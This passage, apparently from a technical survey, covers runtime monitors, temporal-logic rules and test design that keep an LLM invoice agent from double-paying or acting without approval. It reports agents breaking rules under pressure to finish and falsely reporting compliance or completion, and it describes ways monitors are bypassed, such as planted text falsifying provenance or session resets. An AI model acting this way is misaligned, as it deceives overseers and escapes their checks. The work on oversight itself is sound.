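|---|---|---|
| "Pay each invoice once" | The bank's receipt for invoice 17 | It pays invoice 17 again |
| "At most three large payments without approval" | The number it has made | It makes a fourth |
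| The approval for invoice 31 | The record that it has used the approval | It uses the approval again |
| The promise to email a supplier | The record that it sent the email | It sends the email twice |

Extracting rules from user messages wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because receipts come from tools. Clearing old tool results can directly cause the first one by removing the bank's receipt. A summary that includes "invoice 17 paid" is more useful, but it doesn't show whether the bank confirmed the payment or the agent only assumed it at an earlier step.

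Pinning could make the third mistake more likely. If the harness inserts the manager's approval for invoice 31 after every compaction, the approval looks new each time unless the harness also inserts a note that the agent has already used it. Chen's rules stayed the same throughout an episode, so the 0% violation rate with pinning is little evidence of how well pinning handles permissions that run out.

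Like the designers of CapLease, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals and their use counts outside the prompt, in a place the agent can't modify. This store must also stay unchanged when the harness returns the agent to an earlier point after an error, because doing so can remove a payment from the session history without reversing the payment itself. If the agent loses a receipt, it can ask the bank for a list of payments, but the bank can't tell it which of them used the manager's approval.

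## External monitors that check each action against the history

Keeping approvals and counts outside the prompt protects the accounts agent only if something checks them before each payment. A **monitor** is ordinary software between the model and its tools that checks every proposed tool call against the rules and the trace, then either passes it on or refuses it. Brooker (2026) gives the example of a policy that allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. If software outside the agent enforces that policy, a company can calculate its maximum possible refunds without predicting what the model will do.

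### Three rules for the accounts agent

A monitor can avoid rereading the whole trace before each call by working as a **state machine**, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another when certain events happen. It needs only two states to enforce "pay invoice 23 once". It starts in "unpaid", moves to "paid" when it allows a payment, and then blocks any further payment of that invoice.

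Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes it as the dominant language for specifying how agents should behave. LeanGuard, the monitor built by Sankar and colleagues, uses three operators that refer to earlier events. "**Previous** p" is true if p held at the preceding relevant event. "**Once** p" is true if p held at some earlier event. "p **since** q" is true if q happened earlier and p has held ever since.

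With these operators, three rules for the accounts agent look like this, where i is an invoice number and x an amount:

1. pay(i, x) → ¬ once pay(i)
2. pay(i, x) and x > $10,000 → c < 3 or A(i)
3. A(i) = ¬ change(i) since approve(i)

The arrow means the monitor allows the payment on the left only if the condition on the right is true of the events so far. Rule 1 forbids paying the same invoice twice. In rule 2, c counts the large payments the agent has made on its own authority. Rule 3 defines A(i), a current approval, to mean that the manager has approved invoice i and the amount has not changed since.

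In the table, the agent has already made two large payments on its own authority.

| Event | Invoice 31 paid? | Approval for 31 current? | c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | 2 | |
| Agent proposes $11,000 for invoice 8 | No | No | 3 | Allowed, because c was 2 |
| Agent proposes $12,000 for invoice 31 | No | No | 3 | Refused by rule 2 |
| Manager approves invoice 31 | No | Yes | 3 | |
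| Supplier changes the amount to $12,500 | No | No | 3 | |
| Agent proposes $12,500 for invoice 31 | No | No | 3 | Refused by rule 2 |
| Manager approves the new amount | No | Yes | 3 | |
| Agent proposes $12,500 for invoice 31 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Allowed |
| Agent proposes $12,500 for invoice 31 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Refused by rule 1 |

The agent proposes the same payment of $12,500 three times, and the monitor allows only the second. To apply all three rules to 40 invoices, the monitor needs to store two yes-or-no values per invoice and one number from 0 to 3.

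The variable i lets the monitor track each invoice separately. Without it, paying invoice 4 would block paying invoice 5. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from travel booking, where an agent must check the distance before it books. Checking the route from Toronto to Chicago doesn't count for a trip from Toronto to Montreal.

A limit over a moving period, such as three refunds in any 24 hours, needs more than the operators of plain past-time logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, explains that this logic cannot add up numbers. A small count can be represented as a fixed set of states, but a limit over a moving period fits more naturally in a logic that includes times and totals.

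If a developer has laid out an agent's workflow as a graph of steps, software can also check the rules before the agent runs. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, turn each rule into a state machine and follow it along every path through the graph. Of the 18 workflows they wrote as tests, 55% broke a rule requiring a human approval step. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. An agent that freely chooses its next tool has no such graph, so it still needs a monitor while it runs.

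### When a payment counts as made

Rule 1 depends on which event the monitor records as a payment. If it records a payment only when the bank confirms it, the monitor can allow a second request before the first confirmation arrives.

This problem appears in the documentation for Dogwood, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar, a language whose rules check one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit that sends three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

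AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a one-time approval rule that allows a transfer only if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. The rule counts a transfer as completed only if it returned a successful response, so if a transfer went through but timed out, the approval would still count as unused and the agent could send the money again. Two transfers sent at the same moment could also both pass.

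LeanGuard avoids this by recording an allowed call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. But if the bank then rejects the payment, rule 1 as written would block the invoice forever. A corrected version is

pay(i, x) → ¬ (¬ reject(i) since pay(i))

which forbids a payment only if there has been an earlier one that the bank has not rejected. After a timeout, the monitor must still let the agent resend the request with its original idempotency key, so it has to treat that retry as the same payment.

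### Ways of writing the rules

Dogwood can test whether something happened within a period, count events and add up amounts. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule in the production version can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session, so it can't stop an agent that paid an invoice on Monday from paying it again on Wednesday. If an administrator changes a history-based rule, the service ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history.

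*Sapien* lists the sequences of calls that the agent may make. A language model writes this policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything else. For example, the policy

read_inbox . send_email

allows the agent to send one email after reading the inbox. A second email would not fit the pattern, so *Sapien* refuses it. An asterisk after a call allows any number of repeats. A policy can also store a result and use it later, for example to require that a refund match an amount from the transaction history.

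*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. One of its rules requires an agent to look up the customer's identity and confirm that the customer owns an order before opening it. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, tests the unfinished call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different one. With commercial models that don't reveal next-word probabilities, Agent-C discards the whole call and tries again.

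*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a solver, but specialises in values that pass from one tool to another. In a recorded driving task, an agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to find moving objects without validating it first. The agent later validated the final output, which would look like compliance to a monitor that ignored which item was checked. VIGIL tracks each item by identity, so it can distinguish validating the output from validating the estimate.

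MonPoly is a general monitoring program that predates language model agents. It accepts rules that combine data, order and time, such as "every deletion needs an approval of that object within the past day". Kekatos and colleagues ran it on recorded agent sessions from existing security benchmarks. The table compares these systems by what they guarantee and what their developers or users measured.

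| System | Guarantee | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | No executed call breaks the formal rules | Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 |
| LeanGuard | The same, with a machine-checked proof that the software applies the rules correctly | Forbidden calls that took effect fell from at least 33 to none |
| *Sapien* | No executed call falls outside the generated policy | The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks |
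| VIGIL | Blocks violations that its log reveals | It found 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct |
| MonPoly | None in this test, which replayed old sessions | It flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless sessions |

The perfect scores for Agent-C and LeanGuard mostly confirm that the software works as designed, because the tests used the same formal rules that the monitors enforced. In a more independent test, a language model judged sessions from LeanGuard's evaluation against the full written policy and found violations in 9.7% of sessions without the monitor and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining violations may involve rules that nobody had formalised, although the judge also made mistakes.

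MonPoly had a high rate of false alarms because every transfer looked unapproved. The recordings came from AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the figures in the table, and contained no approvals. On banking tasks, MonPoly flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless sessions. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a simple list of risky actions would have given the same results.

### Why refusing actions cannot keep a promise

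Schneider's result implies that a monitor that can only refuse actions can stop a second payment of invoice 23, but can't make the agent email the supplier about invoice 17. Such a monitor can enforce only **safety properties**. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines these as rules for which every violation reaches a point after which no later action can repair it.

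"Pay each invoice once" is a safety property, but "email the supplier eventually" is not, because the agent could always send the email next. A monitor that halted the agent for not having sent the email might do so just as the agent was about to send it.

The system built by Xiao and colleagues treats a required action as pending until the agent performs it, and reports a failure if the session ends first. VIGIL also judges duties at the end of a run. A check at that point is useful for an audit but comes too late for the agent to keep its commitment. *Sapien*'s developers say it doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its work. Dogwood's planned features include rules about what must eventually happen, according to InfoQ.

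Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later showed that monitors that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce some rules that a halting monitor can't. For invoice 17, such a monitor could send the email itself when the bank confirms the payment. Someone would have to specify the email's contents in advance, which is easy for a standard notice and harder for a reply that depends on the conversation.

### Working out what the agent still owes

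A monitor can also block the agent's attempt to finish. This turns "email the supplier eventually" into "don't finish before emailing the supplier", which the monitor can enforce. In MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' monitor, an unfulfilled obligation is an **open duty**, and the monitor blocks the call that ends the task while any duty is open.

Blocking an agent from ending a task gives it no guidance on what to do instead. In PushBench, agents that could not finish early often submitted the same items again, and Anand and colleagues found that agents without guidance could keep attempting blocked calls. MENTOR therefore also recommends a call that would make progress.

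MENTOR treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. It works out in advance which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. In the travel example, the manual forbids flights of less than 500 km. MENTOR blocks any booking until the agent has checked the distance, and it recommends that check. If the distance is 700 km, the agent may book a flight, but it can't end the task until the airline confirms the booking. Across three benchmarks, MENTOR raised the compliance of small open models above that of commercial models without a monitor. A company would still need an exception for duties that the agent can't fulfil, such as sending an email to an address that no longer exists. Otherwise, the agent could never finish the task.

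Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, compute the missing actions exactly. Their system, built for voice assistants in cars, checks each reply before the driver hears it and before any of its actions take effect. It estimates what the car's state would be after the proposed actions, then calculates

owed actions = required actions − (actions already taken + actions in the draft)

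When the assistant turns on the air conditioning, one rule requires it to close every window that is more than 20% open. Suppose the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The software returns two calls to close the driver's and passenger's windows, and the assistant adds them to its draft.

The same software rejects a claim such as "I have closed all windows" if the assistant hasn't made the calls to close them. For the accounts agent, it could catch both a forgotten email to a supplier and a false claim that the email was sent.

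The measured gain was modest. On 30 hidden test tasks, an assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 with these checks succeeded in at least one of three tries on 80% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded in all three tries on 53.3%, compared with 50%, a difference of one task. Each try used 362,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2.

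Both systems need someone to write the duty down first. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, studied duties that an agent has to infer, such as deleting a decrypted copy of customer records after using it. Among coding sessions in which an agent using GLM-5.3 produced a program that passed its functional tests, the agent left a safety duty unfulfilled in 56.9% and took a forbidden action in 30%. The benchmark is designed to expose security flaws, so these rates may be much lower in ordinary work.

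The researchers then asked 14 models to list the unfulfilled duties in recorded sessions. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of them. A model they trained on 40,000 artificial examples found 57.5%, but it gave exactly the right list in only 21.7% of sessions. The models did worse when a duty arose early in a session or when a session had several duties. Two experienced engineers agreed on the complete list 82.2% of the time before they discussed their differences, so the task is somewhat ambiguous even for people. A language model can help find duties that nobody recorded, but a ledger is a much more reliable way to track promises the agent has made explicitly.

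### Assumptions behind the guarantees

LeanGuard has the strongest formal guarantee of these systems. Sankar and colleagues state that the agent can't make a change the formal policy forbids if the monitor's information matches the real environment and every consequential call passes through the monitor. Either condition can fail in practice, and the formal policy may differ from what the company meant.

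**The translation may be wrong.** A proof that software applies a formula correctly doesn't show that the formula matches the written rule. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft LeanGuard's rules, then corrected them by hand. Two of the final rules, including one that limits changes to an order, were still stricter than the written policy, and these two alone stopped 164 calls. MENTOR's developers have one model translate the manual and another write test cases, then revise the rules until they agree with the test cases. They note that agreement is evidence of a good translation, not proof. *Sapien* has less protection against such errors because it writes a new policy for each task and nobody reviews it.

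**The monitor may not recognise equivalent actions.** Rule 1 works only if every way of paying invoice 23 produces the event pay(23). If the agent can also pay by card through a different tool, the monitor has to map both calls to that event. Sorting tools by name can also go wrong. Kekatos and colleagues first treated any tool name containing "ack" as an approval, which accidentally included tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%.

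Terminal commands are harder to classify, because a short command can run a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. A monitor then checks what the command did and either makes the changes permanent or discards them. For example, it allows an agent to upload a report, but refuses the same command after the agent has copied confidential data into that report. Tether tracks where sensitive data goes, so it would need additional rules to count payments.

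**Some actions may bypass the monitor.** VIGIL assumes a complete log and can't detect what happens inside a script that makes no tool calls. Tether blocked every attack it could trace, but it can't follow data in detail through databases or background programs. Dogwood's rules apply only if the gateway and all its tools are in the same AWS account and region. Even a call that the monitor approves can become invalid before it runs. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) points out that Cedar only returns a decision, and another program carries out the action later, when the facts may have changed. Checking authority when the action takes effect, as Santos-Grueiro proposes, closes this gap.

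**The recorded history may be false.** Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checked where a payment's details had come from. An attacker who planted one line in the text the agent read could defeat the check in 94% to 99% of the cases it would otherwise have caught. Requiring the details to come from a specific look-up stopped this attack without causing more false alarms. Dogwood counts actions within a session, but the software that calls the service supplies the session number, so it can reset a limit of three transfers by starting a new session. AWS warns customers not to rely on such limits against a caller who controls that number.

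The accounts agent's rules raise the same problem, because a supplier changes an amount by ordinary email and something has to turn that email into the event change(31). MENTOR uses a language model for this, which can make mistakes. It is safer to record the approved amount and compare it with the proposed payment, as CapLease does.

### False alarms and lost tasks

A monitor can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, the success rate fell from 72.7% without LeanGuard to 68.9% when the monitor refused calls without explanation. It was 70.9% when each refusal identified the rule the call had broken. Agents later completed 48 of the refused actions correctly with explanations, compared with 34 without them. The effect varied by model, and the largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with explanations (71.2%) than without them (75.9%).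 Each task ran only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The same monitor, LeanGuard, interfered far more on a security benchmark, where success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The loss came from the permissions the researchers had set, not from errors in the monitor. The agents were allowed to read but not to change anything, so LeanGuard correctly refused many actions that the tasks required. On telephone-company tasks, which required no changes, it had no effect on success.

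Agent-C appeared to improve performance, with the success rate rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. However, Kamath and colleagues counted a task as successful only if the agent also followed the rules, so some of the gain may come from tasks the agents had already been completing by breaking them. *Sapien* performed within a few percentage points of an agent without a monitor. Tether wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 5.0% on another, partly because it treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data between them.

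Checking the rules takes very little time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) measured this time in microseconds per event, excluding any calls to a language model. The delay becomes noticeable when a monitor uses a model to interpret an email or sends a draft back for revision.

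## How to measure these failures

A monitor can refuse a second payment, but a company also needs to know how often its agent attempts one. Suppose it tests the accounts agent with a simulated bank. The payment for invoice 23 times out, and the agent pays again, then finds both payments in the list and gets one refunded. The supplier ends up with the right amount, so a test that checks only the final balances passes the run despite the duplicate payment.

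### Four ways to grade a run

| Method | What the grader examines | Result for the refunded payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Balances and records at the end | Pass | Misses reversed actions and skipped steps |
| Ledger of effects | Everything the services carried out | Fail | Needs services that record every effect |
| Exact matching of receipts | Whether each receipt appears the right number of times | Fail, if each payment has its own receipt | Can mistake a formatting error for an action |
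| Replay of a saved history | An old run, which a program checks or an agent continues | Fail, if the history contains both payments | Limited to what the history recorded |

In LIMBO trials of four models, nearly every episode with a fault ended with all the required results in place. But Li's ledger showed that every action took effect exactly once in only 59% to 79% of those episodes, depending on the model. A stricter final check could catch duplicates that remained, but not ones the agent had reversed.

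Final-state grading also misses skipped steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs by three models from 2025 that τ-bench had counted as successes, and found violations in 27% to 78% of them, such as telling a customer about a policy that didn't exist. GPT-5 judged the runs, so these figures are uncertain. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, it counted any message that combined text with a tool call as a violation, and combining them matters much less than a missing approval.

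Exact matching works best when every request has a new identifier. In the procurement projects, new work-order numbers let Zhang and colleagues distinguish a repeated step from a reply that only quoted the old receipt.

Replay can mean running a monitor over old recordings or having an agent continue from a saved history. Kekatos and colleagues did the first, which takes little compute but can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) did the second, with six models taking over unfinished tasks. The models repeated a successful update in 12 of 2,316 continuations when given the recent transcript, and in 18 of 2,316 when given a structured record of the task's state.

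A grader also has to decide how much one violation counts. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, combine the trace, the services' own logs and a snapshot of the final state, and calculate

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

where α + β = 1, and robustness measures recovery from injected errors. Any forbidden action sets safety to zero, so an agent can't make up for one double payment by paying 39 other invoices correctly.

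### Why reports and model judges are weak evidence

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a ledger, since agents reported completion in 90% of the LIMBO episodes that contained a duplicate. Using another model as a judge may not solve the problem. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested such judges on runs from a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and software then inserted one fault into each copy of these runs, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility.

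Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge running Qwen2.5-14B, which saw only the request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. But it flagged the correct originals just as often. Mohammadi measures this with paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For the faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was zero. The judge's apparent success came entirely from its tendency to raise alarms.

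The same model did much better when it could read every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed most invented promises in the final reply. It flagged one of the four test sentences every time, but the other three in only one of 42 cases. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every correct run.

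Other comparisons also favour checking with ordinary software when the rule is precise enough. Ye and colleagues found that a model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that their combined grader detected. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's actual state agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed with them on 95. A company could use a program to count payments and a model judge for questions such as whether an email kept a loosely worded promise.

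### Designs that isolate a cause

**Paired worlds** are two versions of a task in which the agent sees the same history but a hidden fact differs, such as whether a timed-out payment went through. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent that retries without checking fails in the version where the first attempt succeeded, and an agent that finishes without checking fails in the version where it didn't.

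Hidden differences can spoil such pairs. *AGIBenchmark* compares the complete histories because an earlier identifier can reveal the answer even when the error messages match. The simulator in *FinalityBench* originally drew a different number of random values for successful and failed payments, which changed unrelated delays and faults. After its developer fixed this and related problems, the number of pairs that were indistinguishable under all five test seeds rose from one to all 45.

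Pairs can also change which strategy looks best. One scripted *FinalityBench* policy shipped goods at the first sign of payment. It had the second-highest accuracy of the nine policies, at 65.7%, because most payments eventually settled. But it lost the most money on the pairs, because it shipped whether or not the payment was going to settle.

**Trap turns** are requests that an agent should not carry out, like those in the procurement projects. Zhang and colleagues spread them among ordinary requests so that an agent could not identify them by position. To check that a correct agent could pass, they also ran a scripted perfect agent, which passed all 200 of its trials.

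**Negative cases** test whether the agent holds back when acting would be wrong, as in the TriggerBench conversations where the user had already solved the problem. A test of a prohibition also needs a similar case in which the action is allowed, because otherwise an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

**Repeated runs from one checkpoint** all start from the same saved conversation, database and tools, so differences between models can't come from choices they made earlier in the task.

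### What repeated runs from checkpoints found

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) restarted three models from 18 checkpoints in simulated banking conversations. The table shows the number of checkpoints at which a model broke a rule at least once, and the number at which it did so in at least two repetitions under the same conditions.

| Model | Any violation | Repeated violation |
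|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 18 (33.3%) | 4 of 18 (22.2%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3 of 18 (16.7%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 18 (5.6%) | 1 of 18 (5.6%) |

These figures are shares of checkpoints, and a checkpoint counts if even one of its continuations contains a violation. The share of continuations with a violation could therefore be lower. There were 193 usable continuations across the three models.

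The rates are very imprecise because there were only 18 checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were a random sample, the 95% intervals would run from about 16% to 56% for Gemini and from 1% to 26% for Fable. The researchers had also inspected some of the checkpoints beforehand, and AI raters graded the continuations.

The repetitions are still informative about individual failures. At one checkpoint, Gemini took an irreversible step without the required verification in all three repetitions, and again in all three when its prompt told it to check the requirements first. At another, it made a permitted change to one account and then made the same change to an account that didn't qualify, so a test that stopped after the first action would have missed the failure.

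### Where a rule appears and pressure to finish

An agent may also follow a rule in one test and break it in another because of how the test presents the task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent could fully meet its goal only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring someone else's approval. The correct response was to do what the rules allowed, then stop and report. Software graded violations in 13,968 runs of twelve open models, using the tools' logs and the final state.

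Lee and colleagues put each rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also varied the pressure to continue. In the persistent condition, the prompts told the agent to finish the job, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows the average share of runs with a violation.

| Location of the rule | Without persistence | With persistence |
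|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Repeated prompting explains at most half of the increase. In 50% of the pairs where an agent broke the rule only with persistence, it did so before the harness had sent it back to work. So the initial instruction was enough in many cases. Persistent agents also made more tool calls (a median of 41 per run, versus 22), which gave them more opportunities to break a rule.

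The agents had usually read the rule. It had appeared in a tool's output before 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, and in 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written it down in its reasoning. The rule's location may not explain the whole gap, because an agent given a document rule also had to learn from its tools whether the rule covered the current item, while the user's instruction named the items directly.

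The averages hide large differences between models. With persistence, document-rule violations ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues also ran versions in which no rule prohibited the action. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took that action least often in these versions, so some of its apparent compliance came from not doing the work. Each model did each task once per condition, and the study included no proprietary models.

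In 12 of 20 sampled violations that happened only with persistence, Gemma 4 26B falsely stated in its final report that it had complied. Qwen3.8-27B did so in none of 10.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

A low error rate per action can still mean that most long tasks contain an error. If each of n independent actions goes wrong with probability p, then

chance of at least one slip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

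If an agent slips on 0.5% of its actions, the chance of at least one slip in 200 actions is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. To have a 95% chance of completing all 200 without a slip, the agent would need a slip rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900 actions.

Clean test results also show only that the failure rate is probably below some limit. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate p is about 1%, found by solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

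Graders have the same problem. Mohammadi's better judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but by a slightly stricter calculation its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained a fault, nearly half of its alarms could be false.

### When errors are not independent

Errors within a task often have a common cause. Suppose a bad summary makes an agent repeat 20 payments in 5% of its runs, while the other runs are perfect. With 200 actions per run, the average error rate is 0.5%, but only 5% of runs contain an error, compared with 63% if errors were independent. A company that knows only the average rate can't tell whether its errors are concentrated in a few runs or spread across many.

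Test runs can also resemble one another too closely. Li's episodes came from only twelve task templates, so Li estimated how many independent episodes they were worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the average number of runs per template, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within a template. If a company did 300 runs from 12 templates and ρ were 0.2, they would give about as much information as 52 independent runs. If none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5.6%. The company also couldn't estimate ρ from results with no failures, so it would have to assume a value or use more varied tasks.

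### Success on every step and on every run

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Per-step accuracy | Individual steps handled correctly |
| Strict episode success | Runs without a single error |
| Pass@k | Tasks the agent passes at least once in k runs |
| Pass^k | Tasks the agent passes in all k runs |

Per-step accuracy helps locate errors but makes a long task look safer than it is. Strict success suits rules such as "pay each invoice once", because one duplicate payment is a failure even if the agent handles every other invoice correctly. Averaging partial scores can also hide such failures. On one task in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, a Gemini model averaged 0.939 out of 1 but fully passed only one of eight attempts.

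Pass^k measures whether success is repeatable. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its runs on τ-bench's shop tasks but passed only 58% of the tasks in all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, pass^4 would have been 0.79⁴, or 39%. It was higher because the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Pass@4, which counts only the best of the four attempts, was 92% and would be a misleading measure for a payment agent.

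Injected errors can reveal unreliability that doesn't show up in pass@k, the share of tasks an agent passes at least once in k runs. In *Claw-Eval*, they barely changed pass@3 but lowered pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three runs, by up to 24 percentage points. Pass^k still misses any failure the grader doesn't check for. If the test checks only final balances, an agent that pays an invoice twice and refunds one payment in every run gets a perfect pass^k.

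An agent can be consistent without succeeding often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, when it repeats a task. In a March 2026 copy of Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, an agent with 32.1% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.69, while one with 56.2% accuracy scored 0.35. The first agent was more consistent partly because it kept failing the same tasks. The leaderboard uses only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because the others had faults such as answer keys that contained errors or contradicted the policy.

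### What benchmarks leave out of their logs

Existing recordings of agent runs often lack the facts needed to check a rule that depends on earlier events. Kekatos and colleagues searched three security benchmarks for explicit approvals and found them in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC runs and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. None of the benchmarks recorded real timestamps or structured descriptions of the state before and after each action.

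Adding a field for approvals would not be enough for AgentDojo, because each run contains only one user message and the user never has a chance to approve a proposed action. By contrast, in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations, the user gave clear permission before the agent changed anything.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the information, approval, session, state before, state after, and how much the system trusts the source. Tests of once-only rules also need the idempotency key and separate records of the request and its effect. Otherwise, testers can't tell from the log whether two requests produced one payment or two. To find out why an agent failed, they also need the exact context the model received, including any summary.

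### A test plan for the invoice agent

1. **Build the simulated services.** The bank and email service should keep a ledger that the agent can't edit, with the fields above. The bank should be able to lose a request, delay it or deliver it twice.

2. **Test the grader.** A scripted agent that follows every rule should pass all cases. Scripts that pay on every request, or never pay, should fail.

3. **Create paired cases.** Place these among 40 invoices, in varying positions. In the first pair the agent can't see the difference when the timeout occurs. In the others it can.

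| Situation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The payment for invoice 23 times out | The request was lost, so the agent should resend it with the same key | The request is delayed, so the same response should still produce one payment |
| The manager mentions invoice 23 after payment | It is a re-mention, so the agent should cite the receipt | The supplier returned the money and the manager orders a new payment, so the agent should pay once |
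| A fourth large payment is due | There is no new approval, so the agent should ask | There is a new approval for this payment, so the agent should use it once |
| The payment for invoice 17 goes out | The supplier expects an email, so the agent should send one | The supplier has said it needs no email, so the agent should send none |

4. **Change one condition at a time.** Compare runs with and without compaction before the critical step, with the rule in the manager's message or a policy document, and with or without an instruction to keep going until everything is finished.

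5. **Measure the overall failure rate.** Run 300 different batches once each, because repeating ten batches 30 times would provide much less independent evidence. Report strict success, then list duplicates, missing payments, unauthorised payments and broken promises separately.

6. **Find the cause of each failure.** Restart the agent at least ten times from just before the error. Then restore the missing rule, the missing receipt or an accurate list of paid invoices, one at a time. If the receipt alone stops the second payment, the agent had probably lost its record of the first. If the agent pays again with all three in its context, better memory is unlikely to help.

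7. **Set the acceptable rate in advance.** Even with no double payments in 300 independent batches, the true rate could be close to 1% of batches. A company that processes one batch on each of 250 working days could then still have two or three batches a year with a double payment.
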